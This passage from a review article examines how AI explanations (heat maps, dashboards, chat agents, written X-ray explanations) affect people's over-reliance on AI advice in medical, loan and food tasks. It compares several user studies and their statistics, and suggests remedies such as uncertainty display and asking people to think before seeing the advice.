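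The biased model's wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy, and the heat maps neither prevented this nor made it worse. Accuracy with the biased model was 2.3 points higher with maps than without (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also found that heat maps made little difference. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not significant. In these clinical studies, heat maps didn't protect people from bad advice, but they didn't clearly make people more likely to accept it either.

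### The loan-approval study

In the loan study by He and colleagues, 306 participants judged each application before and after seeing an AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other four groups could also explore explanations, each with a different interface: the dashboard, the scripted chat, an "evaluative" version of that chat, or the agent built on GPT-4. The evaluative chat directed people's attention to the three features they had said mattered most in their first decision.

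| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

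All four groups that received explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less than the group that received none. The agent group also resisted it significantly less than the dashboard group, but the scripted chat group did not differ significantly from the dashboard group. Only the scripted chat group switched to right advice significantly more often than the group without explanations. This result is uncertain because the overall test (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues had set to allow for multiple comparisons.

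Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = 0.059). Overall, people were right 64.5% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every AI prediction. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, but there was no clear sign that they helped people tell when they should.

Much of the drop in people's resistance to wrong answers occurred with the dashboard, which involved no conversation. RSR fell by 0.28 from no explanation to the dashboard, and by another 0.18 from the dashboard to the agent. The dashboard mostly showed charts, so people could over-rely on the AI without fluent text or a chat window.

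He and colleagues report in their abstract that chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests did not support the claim about understanding. They describe the claim about trust as partially supported, which is generous. Of their three trust scales, only the one for how understandable and predictable the AI seemed differed significantly between groups, and that difference was between having explanations and not having them. The chat groups scored only slightly higher on this scale than the dashboard group, and the difference was not significant.

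### Did an illusion of understanding cause it?

He et al. suggest that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, and that a more natural conversation strengthened it. Some correlations fit this idea. People who found the explanations more useful were less likely to resist wrong advice (r = −0.30), and so were people who reported more trust in the AI (r = −0.20). But following the AI could also have raised these ratings, since people who have followed its advice ten times may rate it highly to be consistent. Unlike Chromik et al., He et al. didn't test people's understanding and then ask them to rate it again.

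Trust alone does not easily explain why the agent group resisted wrong advice least, because its trust ratings were slightly lower than those of the dashboard and other chat groups. Its members also did worst at naming the features that SHAP ranked highest. However, people who matched SHAP's ranking better were less likely to resist wrong advice (r = −0.30), although they made more accurate decisions overall (r = 0.33). Perhaps learning which features a model uses leads people to rely on those features too, even when the model is wrong.

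The agent result is also less certain than the others. He and colleagues added this condition after preregistering the study and recruited its participants separately, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that they were comparable with the rest. Participants could also ask the agent for its own opinion, such as whether the applicant was creditworthy. If it agreed with the prediction, they may have treated its reply as a second opinion supporting it. The extra over-reliance could therefore come from fluent explanations, additional advice, longer sessions or differences between the participants. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models might explain the predictions better or more persuasively.

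### Does language itself make people over-rely?

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested written explanations without dialogue. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw only the AI's finding for 20 X-rays, the finding and a Grad-CAM map for 20, the finding and a written explanation for 20, and all three for the last 20. A model trained on radiology reports wrote the explanations, which described details such as an abnormality's location and size.

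When the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than people with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with a map alone. When the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors, people with text alone were about 6 points more accurate than people with a map or with both, because they were more willing to accept the advice. Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

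Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, not whether it was faithful to the model. An explanation can describe an X-ray well and still support the wrong diagnosis. In such cases, people given text explanations were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people given no explanation. Making explanations more factual could therefore make an AI's mistakes more convincing.

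The study also provides good evidence that people can take an explanation as a sign of an AI's competence. The same image classifier made every prediction, but the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI. Participants judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with text. They ranked text as the most helpful kind of explanation and heat maps as the least helpful, slightly below no explanation.

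Kayser and colleagues show that people can over-rely on written explanations even without a conversation, but they don't show that language itself was the cause. The text contained details that a heat map can't show, such as how severe or certain a finding was. A better test would compare full sentences with short labels on the X-ray that give the same details. Adding a map while keeping the text also made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because the map showed clinicians where to look, so they could compare the written description with the X-ray.

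In the loan study, people over-relied on a dashboard made mostly of charts, and putting the same methods into a scripted chat made little further difference. Together, the two studies suggest that over-reliance can occur without dialogue or language, but that fluent language may increase it. No study of such decisions seems to have separated the effect of taking turns from the effect of fluent text.

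### When more agreement helps

Accepting more advice can be an improvement if the advice is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that combined several kinds of data. Some people saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw a written explanation and separate advice based on each kind of data. The extra information didn't make people any better at telling right advice from wrong. Those who had it accepted right advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%).

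Even so, the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

change = p × (increase in accepting right advice) − (1 − p) × (increase in accepting wrong advice)

The published percentages imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time. Weighting the two changes accordingly gives a net gain of 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4, or about 5.1 points. With the same changes in behaviour, the extra information would do more harm than good only if the AI were right less than about 47% of the time.

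People in this experiment also overrode the AI too often. They overrode it in 30.5% of cases across all versions of the display, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) mentions that some people in other settings have similarly rejected a model's predictions even when it was much more accurate than they were.

This is a reasonable reply to the sceptics if the only aim is higher average accuracy. But hospitals and banks often keep a person involved to catch the AI's mistakes, and people get worse at this when an explanation makes them agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the mistakes fall mostly on one group of patients or applicants, as they would with a biased model, a higher average does little to help that group.

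Earlier studies of chatbots found the same weakness. *The Decision to Verify* describes one in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. In another, people with access to AI checked facts less when answering medical questions and did worse.

### Stating uncertainty

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made most of its mistakes when it was less confident. It made eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, seven of them among the 25 on which it was least confident. The same was true of the book reviews. Someone who carefully checked only the less confident half could therefore have caught most of the mistakes. Several participants noticed this and set a cutoff, such as accepting any answer with confidence above 85%.

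It isn't clear how much seeing the AI's confidence scores helped people, because everyone who saw its answers also saw the scores. The scores were reliable only because the researchers had corrected them, as neural networks often produce scores that are too high. And people who use a confidence cutoff can still accept wrong answers that score above it.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied less on language models that expressed uncertainty. Relying less is an improvement only if people don't also reject more correct answers.

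### Showing evidence for and against

Another remedy is to show the case against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that supported each side of a review, and also tested an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI was less confident. The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but did not significantly improve their final accuracy. People who doubted a wrong answer still had to find the right one, and they also had to catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

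The evaluative chat in the loan study was based on Miller's later proposal that software should give evidence for and against people's own decisions. It did not reduce over-reliance, with an RSR of 0.26 compared with 0.23 for the scripted chat. But this wasn't a strong test of the proposal, because the chat showed people how the features they had chosen figured in the model's explanations rather than making the best case against its prediction. People also still saw the prediction.

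### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think for themselves before they accepted an answer. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, answer first themselves, or click a button to see the advice. The results for these three designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them:

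| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Making people think reduced over-reliance, but they still did much worse than people without AI on the cases the AI got wrong. The study doesn't show how much of this was due to the explanations, because everyone who saw advice could also see an explanation. Some participants who saw the advice immediately also saw a warning when the AI was unsure, but the warning made no significant difference.

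People who had to think first caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared immediately and about 67% of the time if they had to think first. Delaying the advice may therefore be most useful when a mistake would be serious or the AI is unsure, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest doing so only in selected cases.

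When the AI was wrong, people also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick the one that led to the most over-reliance.

The designs didn't help everyone equally. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong, with gains of 21 and 17 percentage points respectively.

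The loan study suggests that having people answer first does not by itself prevent over-reliance. All participants made a decision before they saw the AI's prediction, yet the agent group still gave up most of its correct answers when the AI disagreed. Over-reliance might have been worse without this step, but answering first offers little protection if people then spend a long time reading reasons to change their answer.

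### Warnings and explanations that are easy to check

A general warning about AI may change people's opinion of AI without changing their behavior, so measuring only trust could make the warning seem more effective than it is. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source of information but didn't reduce the influence of specific false statements on their reasoning.

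*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists explanations among the remedies for over-reliance, citing a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. An explanation is most likely to help if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. For example, when a chat answers a question about a contract and quotes the supporting sentence, the reader can check that sentence in seconds, but a SHAP chart for a refused loan gives the reader no quick way to find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.
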